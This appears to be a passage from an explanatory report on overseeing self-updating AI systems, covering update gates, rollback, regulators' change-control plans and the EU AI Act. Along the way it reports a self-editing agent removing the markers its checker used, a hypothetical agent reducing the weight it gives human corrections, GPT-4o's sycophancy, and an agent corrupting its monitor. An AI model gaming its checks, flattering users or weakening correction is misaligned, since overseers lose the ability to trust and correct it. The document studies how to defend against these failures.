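4. Monitor it, preferably with measures that the update rule isn't trying to raise.
5. Extend it to everyone, and keep the old version ready for rollback.

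Regulators already accept a related idea for some medical devices, approving a plan for future changes in advance.

The third step works best for very large services. Cursor's Tab model handled 400 million requests a day in 2025. If an update gave harmful answers to 1 request in 100,000, releasing it to 1 percent of users would cause about 40 harmful answers on the first day, which may be enough to notice, compared with 4,000 in a full release. In a hospital where a model reads 100 scans a day, 1 percent is one scan a day, so at the same error rate the first harmful error would take about 270 years to appear on average.

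### How the errors accumulate

The gate itself makes mistakes. Say the bank considers an update harmful if the updated filter fails at least once in 1,000 transfers, and accepts an update only after 3,000 trials without a failure. A harmful update then has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. If 40 harmful updates come along, each with that chance and each tested on a separate sample, the chance that at least one passes is

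1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

If one update in ten is harmful, it takes about 400 updates to produce 40 harmful ones, or 83 days at one update every five hours.

The bank can keep the total risk within 5 percent by making the gate stricter each time. It allows the k-th gate an error of

0.05/(k(k + 1))

This is 2.5 percent for the first update and about 0.8 percent for the second. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most of the terms cancel in the sum, and the total after n gates is 0.05 × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is always less than 0.05. The chance that any harmful update passes is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays below 5 percent however long the system runs.

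A smaller error requires more trials. To reduce the error to α, the bank needs about ln(1/α)/0.001 trials without a failure. The table shows how many trials this takes for a few updates. The last column gives the chance that a good update passes, where "good" means that the filter fails only once in 10,000 transfers after the update.

| Update | Error allowed | Clean trials needed | Chance that a good update passes |
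|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 3,700 | 69% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 7,700 | 46% |
| 40th | 0.003% | 10,400 | 35% |
| 400th | 0.00003% | 15,000 | 22% |

The number of trials grows slowly. The first 40 gates need a total of about 344,000, compared with 120,000 if the bank had kept the error at 5 percent. The last column is more worrying, because by the fortieth update the bank is rejecting about two in three good updates. It could tell good updates from bad more reliably by tolerating a few failures, but each test would then need many more trials.

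Each gate also needs fresh test cases. If the bank reuses the same 3,000 transfers and the update rule is given feedback on which candidates passed, the filter can become good at only those transfers. The 5 percent also applies only to harms that the test measures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had nearly all of these steps in place when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

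A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the gate did. Results from automated tests on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good, and the small group of users in a trial release seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI chose the good results over the testers' impression and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

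The trial release was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judged it partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update included a new training reward based on the same kind of ratings. The trial was therefore partly measuring what the model had been trained to increase. A stricter error allowance wouldn't have helped, because a check that doesn't test for sycophancy can miss it every time.

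OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Overseers who approve changes one at a time can miss their combined effect.

Rollback worked, but it took time. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night engineers changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

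This was a favourable case for rollback because people had made the update, knew which one was at fault, and had the version before it. A system with a new version every five hours would produce 24 versions in the five days from the start of the release to the end of the rollback. Engineers who had saved them all could find the faulty update in about five tests by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on, provided the fault persisted once it appeared. Without saved versions, they would have to guess which update was at fault.

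Rollback can't undo advice that people have already acted on. It may also leave part of θ unchanged. OpenAI found that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse. If engineers restore an agent's old weights but keep the notes it has written since, they get an untested combination. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release and would revise how it uses feedback, which amounts to repairing the update rule as well as the model.

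### Putting the gate out of reach

OpenAI's model could not change the tests, but an agent that edits its own code may be able to. For example, one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that a checking program relied on.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) that a gate is not a safety mechanism if the agent can loosen or delete it. They suggest keeping the gate in an outside approval system, in hardware, or in monitoring software that the agent can't modify, and having the agent submit proposed changes from a sandbox, an isolated copy of its working environment. They concede that each option has limits. Saved versions of the agent need the same protection, since an agent that can overwrite them can accidentally prevent a rollback.

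Their main concern is a system that behaves well but no longer responds to correction. They imagine a learner that takes in two signals, rewards for its task and corrections from people. A simple version of its update is

change in θ = w₁ × task reward + w₂ × correction

If the agent can edit its own update rule, it may find that it scores better with a smaller w₂. Once w₂ has fallen from 1 to 0.01, 100 corrections have the effect that one used to have. Nobody would see this in ordinary tests, because the agent still does its task well and still runs its update procedure after every correction.

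In June 2026 Wang and colleagues therefore proposed testing for what they call teachability, meaning that an agent can still learn new information from people after any series of changes it is allowed to make. One test gives the agent a fixed batch of corrections and measures how much its behaviour changes. Another checks whether it can unlearn a particular behaviour within set limits on examples and computing.

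At the bank, engineers could take a copy of the filter, show it 100 honest transfers that it had wrongly stopped, and count how many similar transfers it then lets through. If the same lesson fixed 80 percent of such errors in spring but only 20 percent in autumn, the filter has become harder to correct, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. Each update would have to pass two tests, one of how well the filter performs and one of how easily it can be corrected. The second test uses a fixed minimum so that small losses over many updates can't add up unnoticed.

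The experimental support is thin. Wang and colleagues trained one simple classifier up to a set limit and let another continue past it. Both were right about 92 percent of the time on familiar data. After the same batch of corrections, accuracy on other correction examples rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty they report for either figure. Neither classifier edited its own update rule. They describe the study as a toy illustration, and their suggestion that agents will tend to make themselves less teachable is a hypothesis.

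Testing whether correction still works seems worthwhile even so, because every other remedy depends on it. But a system that readily accepts corrections will also accept bad ones, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did when users taught it to post offensive messages. The channel for corrections therefore needs protection from outsiders as much as from the agent.

### Keeping changes outside the weights

Gates are more urgent for humanoid robots, since a bad update can injure someone. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, September 2026), a survey, separates two loops. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts without changing itself. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, it uses its experience to propose a new version of its policy, perception, memory, workflow or model of its own body. The new version takes effect only if it passes a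 check, which operates within limits that people oversee.

This separation gives overseers a definite version to examine, which the X-15's constantly adjusting MH-96 never did.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that researchers increasingly put what a robot learns into small add-on modules, instructions or stored skills, and leave the main weights unchanged. These changes are easier to test, inspect and reverse. For example, if a robot learns to open a new kind of door through a separate module, an engineer can undo the change by removing the module. If the robot learned this by adjusting all its weights, the engineer would have to restore a complete saved copy, and the robot would lose everything else it had learned since that copy was saved.

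Reversible changes can still be harmful. Shao and colleagues' coding agent kept notes that caused it to stop refusing malicious requests. An overseer could have deleted the notes in a second, but would first have had to find out that they were the cause.

Nguyen and colleagues report that verification of updates is gradually shifting from people to world models, which are learned simulators that predict the results of the robot's actions. A world model can try out thousands of movements without breaking anything. But it is only as reliable as what it has learned, and an update that looks safe in simulation may fail on the real robot. Nguyen and colleagues also found that existing systems don't explicitly prevent the loss of abilities that matter for safety, and that current safeguards largely don't cover updates to the robot's model of its own body.

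### What carries over from aircraft to general agents

Simplex works for an aircraft because engineers can define what must not happen in measurable terms and a simple controller can prevent it. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) explains that control engineers' methods depend on explicit mathematical descriptions, which most AI systems don't have. Fallbacks that take over at a set threshold are easier to transfer to AI, but they restrict what it can do.

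An agent that answers customers' letters illustrates the difficulty. No instrument measures whether its advice is harmful. A second language model can monitor the advice, but nobody can verify that monitor either. It is also unclear what the fallback should do. Stopping is harmless if the agent is drafting a letter, but not if it is halfway through moving a company's database or if the customer has just written that he has been shot. And if the agent can run commands on the computer that hosts its monitor, it may be able to corrupt the monitor, which would break the first of Sha's three conditions.

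However, the fallback only has to keep the system safe, not do the agent's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda from October, applies Simplex to machines that contain large general-purpose models. It treats the difference in ability between the complex controller, which provides the performance, and the simple fallback as fundamental to the method.

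Engineers can use this wherever part of an agent's work has a property they can check. An agent that tidies a company's files can have permission to move them but not delete them, much like the fast sorting program. An agent that pays invoices can have a spending limit, but the limit has to apply to the total, because a limit of 100 euros per payment doesn't stop the agent from making 1,000 payments.

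The idea of a recoverable state also applies to systems that revise their own rules. If the bank holds each of an agent's payments for 24 hours, a person can still cancel it, whichever version of the agent ordered it. The delay serves the same purpose as the warehouse robot's braking distance, but it works only if somebody checks the payments in time. An email is harder to protect this way, because a delay often defeats its purpose and nobody can recall it once a person has read it.

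### The price of waiting

Every gate delays good updates along with bad ones. Nguyen and colleagues include both sides of this in the quantity that a robot should maximise. In simplified form, the value of each step of the slow loop is

U − ρ₁D − ρ₂R

where U is how well the robot does its tasks, D is the cost of changing faster than anyone can verify the changes, and R is the cost of losing old abilities. The weights ρ₁ and ρ₂ set how cautious the robot is. A high ρ₁ keeps it close to the version people have checked, even when its surroundings have changed.

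The bank can roughly estimate what its own delay costs. In the earlier example, 20 frauds of 4,000 euros each got through every day until the filter adapted, a loss of 80,000 euros a day. If one update in ten is harmful, a harmful one costs a million euros before anyone notices, and the gate catches 95 percent of them, the gate saves an average of 95,000 euros per update. It is just worth having if it delays each update by one day, which costs 80,000 euros in extra fraud. A three-day delay costs 240,000 euros, so the bank would lose less money without the gate. The result would be different for a system whose harmful updates could kill someone.

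A compromise is to let small changes take effect at once and hold back larger ones. The bank could let its threshold move by up to 500 euros a night, within a range of 3,000 to 6,000 euros, and require a person's approval for anything else. After the first reports of 4,000-euro frauds, the threshold would take three nights to fall from 5,000 to 3,500, and honest customers would start to complain while it was still falling. A malicious report of a 600-euro fraud could lower it to 3,000 at worst, instead of 100. But the limits are a fixed rule too, and fraudsters who discover them can send 2,900 euros at a time until a person notices and changes the limits.

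## How do regulators treat systems that keep learning?

Normally, a manufacturer submits a product, a regulator or an accredited body examines it, and the approval covers only the version submitted. If the manufacturer later changes the product significantly, it applies again. This works tolerably well when a design lasts for years. But a company might want to retrain a diagnostic model every few months, and it could have a better version before the last one is approved. Regulators have to weigh the delay to useful changes against the risk of bad ones, and their answers differ between countries and industries.

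### Approving a change in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. In 2019 it floated the idea of a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device when it first applies to sell it. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and a newer version in August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain:

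1. the modifications that the manufacturer intends to make;
2. the protocol by which it will develop, validate and introduce them;
3. an assessment of their impact.

The maker of a model that reads chest scans might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The protocol might require a test on scans from 500 patients not included in the training data, and forbid a release if the model misses more disease than before. The impact assessment would weigh better readings from the new scanners against the risk of worse readings from the old ones. It should also cover the combined effect of several changes, since OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

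The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it approves them, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each. In the notation of the two formulas, the FDA approves θ₀, limits on θ₁, and a test that θ₁ must pass. The plan is thus a legal version of an update gate. It covers only foreseen changes, so fixing an unexpected problem may still require a new submission.

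### The Fibresolve update

The Californian company IMVARIA used such a plan for Fibresolve, which analyses chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and even experts agree only moderately well when telling them apart. A surgical biopsy can help when the scan is inconclusive, but carries a real risk of complications and death. The FDA authorised the first version of Fibresolve, along with its change plan, in 2024.

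Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe the update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that uses the scan along with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air a person can forcibly breathe out after a full breath). If nobody has measured forced vital capacity, the software uses version 1 instead.

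The plan set minimums for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the tool identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the tool clears). Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior", meaning the data had to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| Requirement | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
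|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity above 30%, loss under 10 points | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity above 80%, loss under 10 points | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. It found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 of the other patients, compared with 29. The two versions disagreed on only 10 patients. Since version 2 was right six more times, it must have been right for eight of those patients and version 1 for two. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11 percent of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that the update did no serious harm, but weak evidence that it helped.

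Doctors who had learned when to trust version 1 would rarely be misled by new errors in version 2. Version 2 was right on 220 of the 222 patients whom version 1 had judged correctly, which gives a compatibility score of 0.99 on the measure that Bansal and colleagues proposed.

A minimum sensitivity of 30 percent would let the tool miss up to 70 percent of cases, but this is more reasonable than it sounds. Doctors use Fibresolve before deciding on an invasive test, and one of those tests, a biopsy taken through the airways, has a reported diagnostic yield of only about 36 percent. The tool is weaker in patients whose lungs still work well. Both versions found only 11.8 percent of cases in that group, so the new inputs did not improve detection in the patients whose disease is hardest to see.

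The test also provides little evidence about patients in 2026, because hospitals collected the data between 2005 and 2018. The same 300 people had already been used to validate version 1. IMVARIA kept them out of the training data, but a reused test set is weaker evidence than a new one. The result is also less certain for the 137 patients whose scans were of the quality Fibresolve is designed for. Specificity in this group was 84.5 percent, with an interval from 76.0 to 90.4, so the data from this group alone can't establish that it exceeds 80 percent.

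Whether an update is compared with the previous version or with the one the FDA originally authorised will matter more with later updates, because for the first update the two are the same. Suppose that five updates each lower sensitivity by 4 points. Each new version is within a 10-point margin of its predecessor, but the fifth is 20 points worse than the original. Compared with the original, the third update would already fail, at 12 points worse. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the framework as a comparison with the originally authorised version, but they mention the prior version when they describe how the protocol applies to subgroups of patients.

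### Locked devices in the United States and China

Fibresolve doesn't learn from the patients it is used on. IMVARIA trained version 2, tested it and froze it, which puts the tool on the third of the five steps. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that, like Fibresolve, medical devices based on machine learning generally remain locked once they are on the market. The FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 such devices by June 2026. That total isn't broken down by whether a device has an approved change plan, so it is unclear how much manufacturers use that route.

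A guideline that China's medical regulator issued in March 2022 explicitly requires the developer of a self-learning algorithm to define how the algorithm learns and within what scope, then lock it by technical means once it is on sale. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, the algorithm may not update automatically unless the developer has submitted the change and the regulator has approved it.

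In practice, China differs from the United States less than it seems to. In both countries, the model used on patients normally doesn't change from day to day. But an American manufacturer with a change plan can install a new version based on its own test, whereas a Chinese manufacturer needs the regulator's approval first.

The Chinese guideline also calls for a traceability analysis, a table connecting the algorithm's requirements, design, source code, tests and risks. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, turned the guideline into a seven-item checklist and applied it to the public review summary of an approved breast-ultrasound tool. The summary covered six of the items but not traceability, which an outsider would need to find out what an update had changed.

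### The argument against locking

In 2019 Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen argued in the journal *Science* that locking a model can harm patients. A locked model keeps applying what it learned from earlier patients while diseases, treatments and scanners change. They wanted regulators to put less effort into deciding in advance which changes to permit and more into continuously monitoring how a device performs.

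A calculation with invented figures shows when they would be right. A locked model checks 1,000 sick patients a year. Because its surroundings change, it misses 20 more of them in the second year than in the first, 40 more in the third, 60 in the fourth and 80 in the fifth. That makes 200 extra missed patients over five years. Suppose that an update at the end of each of the first four years would have prevented all of this, but that each update had a 5 percent chance of introducing a serious fault. If a fault harms N patients before anyone notices, the expected harm from updating is

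4 × 0.05 × N = 0.2N

Locking the system is safer than letting it update only if a fault would harm more than 1,000 people. With good monitoring, a fault might harm 50, which would make updating much safer. Without monitoring, a fault could continue for years.

As Afdideh and colleagues recount, Babic and others reviewed 943 adverse-event reports covering 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, and judged the US FDA's reporting system insufficient for assessing whether the devices were safe and effective. The system relies on people reporting events, such as a malfunction or an injury. If a tool that used to miss 10 patients in 100 now misses 12, there is no event to report, because each miss looks like one that was already expected.

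Software can look for such a decline in other ways. Afdideh and colleagues built a monitor that compares 34 measurements from each new batch of patients with those of earlier patients. Using real records from two hospitals, they tested whether it could distinguish batches from the second hospital from new batches from the first. With 25 patients per batch, a batch from the second hospital got a higher drift score than one from the first 82 percent of the time. With 100 or more, it almost always did. Using a preset alarm threshold, the monitor detected every batch from the second hospital once batches reached 500 patients, and it raised no false alarms.

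A move to a different hospital is a large change, though, and slower drift would be harder to detect. The monitor also checks only the inputs, so it would miss a change in what they indicate, which is the suspected fault in Google Flu Trends. Detecting such a change requires finding out what was actually wrong with each patient.

### The argument for locking

For some devices, checking whether they are still accurate is very difficult. In the Fibresolve study, doctors had surgical tissue from 284 of the 300 patients, so the researchers could be fairly sure who had the disease. The tool is meant to spare people that surgery, so the more hospitals rely on it, the fewer biopsies they do and the less evidence they have that it is still right. A device that kept learning under those conditions would be learning from diagnoses it had helped to make.

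Locking also helps regulators because an inspector can buy a copy of the device and check the version that doctors are using. Doctors all learn about the same device, without the update opacity that Hatherley describes.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Babic and his co-authors' strongest point is about monitoring, and a hospital can monitor a locked device just as well as a changing one. With better monitoring, a manufacturer would know when to prepare the next version, and the device wouldn't need to update itself. For most medical tools, a locked model with close monitoring and quick, planned updates seems better at present. The argument for letting a device adapt on its own is stronger where conditions change faster than any manufacturer could respond, or where the device has to suit one patient.

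### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI in most industries. Under its definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that the Act also covers locked systems and does not put systems that learn in a separate class. The heavier duties depend on what a system is for. A system that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan is "high-risk", but a bank's fraud filter is not, because the Act exempts the detection of financial fraud.

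Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. For example, a model might reject 200 of 1,000 loan applicants from one district, including all 50 who would have failed to repay. If the next update counts every rejected applicant as a bad risk, its data will show a failure rate of 20 percent instead of 5, and the model will reject still more people from that district. The rejected applicants can't correct the error by repaying, because they never received loans.

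Under the EU AI Act, a provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition in Article 3(23), under which a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't require a new assessment.

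That resembles the American plan, but Afdideh and colleagues found no EU procedure equivalent to it, and it remains unclear what counts as a substantial modification. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including loan scoring, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider has to approve the planned changes. Much then depends on how precisely the provider must describe them. A lender could write that its model will retrain monthly on repayment records, with the same inputs, and that a new version will go live only if its error rate on unseen cases is within 1 point of the original's, which an inspector can check. If the lender could write merely that the model will improve with use, almost any change would count as planned.

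### Which of these duties apply yet

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect. The definitions and first bans have applied since February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and most of the rest since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated by its research service in October 2026). Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, start on 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review, start on 2 August 2028.

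Stand-alone systems were originally due to comply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing this took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first such standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

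A lender whose model retrains every night therefore does not yet have a duty under Article 15 to control feedback loops, though it must still obey other laws, such as those on personal data. Makers of medical devices have less freedom because the EU's separate Medical Devices Regulation already applies to them. Zhang and colleagues list the re-evaluation of algorithm updates among that regulation's features.

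### Memory, retrieval and weights under the Act

The EU AI Act has no category for AI agents, and as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on how they change during use. In April, Nannini and colleagues worked out how the definition of a substantial modification might apply to agents, and found that the answer depends on what changes.

| What changes during use | How the Act may treat it |
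|---|---|
| The text of the current conversation, documents the agent looks up, its choice among listed tools | Not a substantial modification, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it |
| Weights that update from use | Possibly a substantial modification, unless the first assessment covered the learning |
| Memory that builds up across sessions and shifts behaviour, or uses of tools that nobody anticipated | Hardest to classify, because the provider may be unable to say whether the agent is still within what it assessed |

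An agent's lasting memory is technically similar to document retrieval, since a saved note and a retrieved document both reach the model as extra text. But the provider can test a fixed collection of documents before release, whereas the agent writes its notes afterwards. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer malicious requests once it had its own notes. That is a reason to treat memory with suspicion, even though many people would expect new weights to be the most serious kind of change.

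The law's concepts come from products that change at a definite moment. Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's guide to product rules, a software update makes something a new product if it alters the original functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. When an agent gradually accumulates notes, it is hard to say when the update took place, and nobody supplies the product a second time. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest tension in the present rules.

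One proposal is for providers to save the agent's memory, list of tools and permissions at regular intervals, compare its behaviour with what they originally assessed, and decide beforehand how much drift should lead to a new assessment. Suppose an agent refunds 50 of 1,000 customers in January and 90 of 1,000 in June. That rise is too large to put down to chance, but it could have an innocent cause, such as a batch of faulty goods. The provider can check by giving June's requests to the version saved in January. If that version also grants about 90 refunds, the rise comes from a change in the customers' requests, but if it grants about 50, the agent itself has changed.

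Nannini and colleagues conclude that, without such records, a provider can't lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They wrote that the requirements were already binding, but that is out of date since the July postponement. Regulators and courts have also not yet taken a position on their interpretation. If it is right, providers will have to keep traceable versions of the first of these agents from December 2027.

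### Learning in flight

European aviation has not adopted any rules specifically for AI, so it has no AI-specific rule that permits an aircraft's software to keep learning in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. In September 2026, the agency still listed them as a proposal in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). That month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different parts of aviation.

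A second document, a proposed new issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, explores Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human user may be far away or absent. Earlier issues covered AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that cooperates with them (Level 2). EASA also extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, the method that Cursor used for its Tab model.

Neither addition permits a system to learn in flight. Engineers can train a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then freeze it before the first flight. EASA's levels rank how much a person takes part, not how much the software changes itself. A locked autopilot with nobody on board could be at Level 3. The MH-96 adjusted its own gains even though a test pilot was flying the aircraft. EASA's public summaries of the two proposals describe techniques and human roles but do not explain how to certify a system that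 keeps learning after approval. Until EASA explains this, a manufacturer would take a considerable risk by designing one.

### What rules attached to a release can miss

For general-purpose models, regulators often attach duties to the model itself. The AI Act, for instance, puts heavier obligations on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that such rules work less well as more of a system's ability comes from what happens after training. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which these rules regulate, but their argument also applies to the company's own safety tests.

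One source of later gains is more computing at the time of use. Suppose a locked model solves a certain hacking problem in 10 percent of attempts, and a program can check whether an attempt worked. A user who lets it try 20 times succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

An evaluator who allowed only one attempt would have recorded 10 percent. Goemans and colleagues cite a real case in which a technique for combining many attempts let a small open model with 4 billion parameters match OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini.

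Other gains come from the software around a model or from information that its developer never had. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 it became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. A government could connect a model to classified data that outside testers are not allowed to see. In all these cases the weights can stay unchanged after release, so a regulator who checks only whether the model has changed will miss these gains.

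Goemans and colleagues expect learning during use to make models more capable and better suited to individual users, but a model that was safe at release could become unsafe if someone feeds it harmful data or if it accidentally unlearns its safety training. They suggest that developers keep testing models after release, but concede that much depends on how the learning works.

They also propose attaching some duties to things other than the model. A company that builds an unusually capable agent on somebody else's model could have to test the whole agent. Rules could give agents identifiers and limit what they may access. Cloud providers could watch for suspicious patterns of computing, though privacy law and cost may prevent it. Regulators could also examine the developer as an organisation, including how it reviews changes and who can stop them. This last approach is attractive for systems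 that revise themselves, because the company remains answerable whichever version is running. But it can become a paperwork exercise or favour large firms that can afford compliance staff, and it doesn't cover people who modify an open model at home.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what an agent can do. The most impressive agents have used the best models available, so a regulator with little staff might do best to focus on those models. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models remain necessary, but reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability with cheap additions, even if the best model still sets the upper limit. A second objection is that many of the alternatives are premature or impractical. Goemans and colleagues admit that some may prove unworkable, but think it better to find out now than after rules for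 models have visibly failed.
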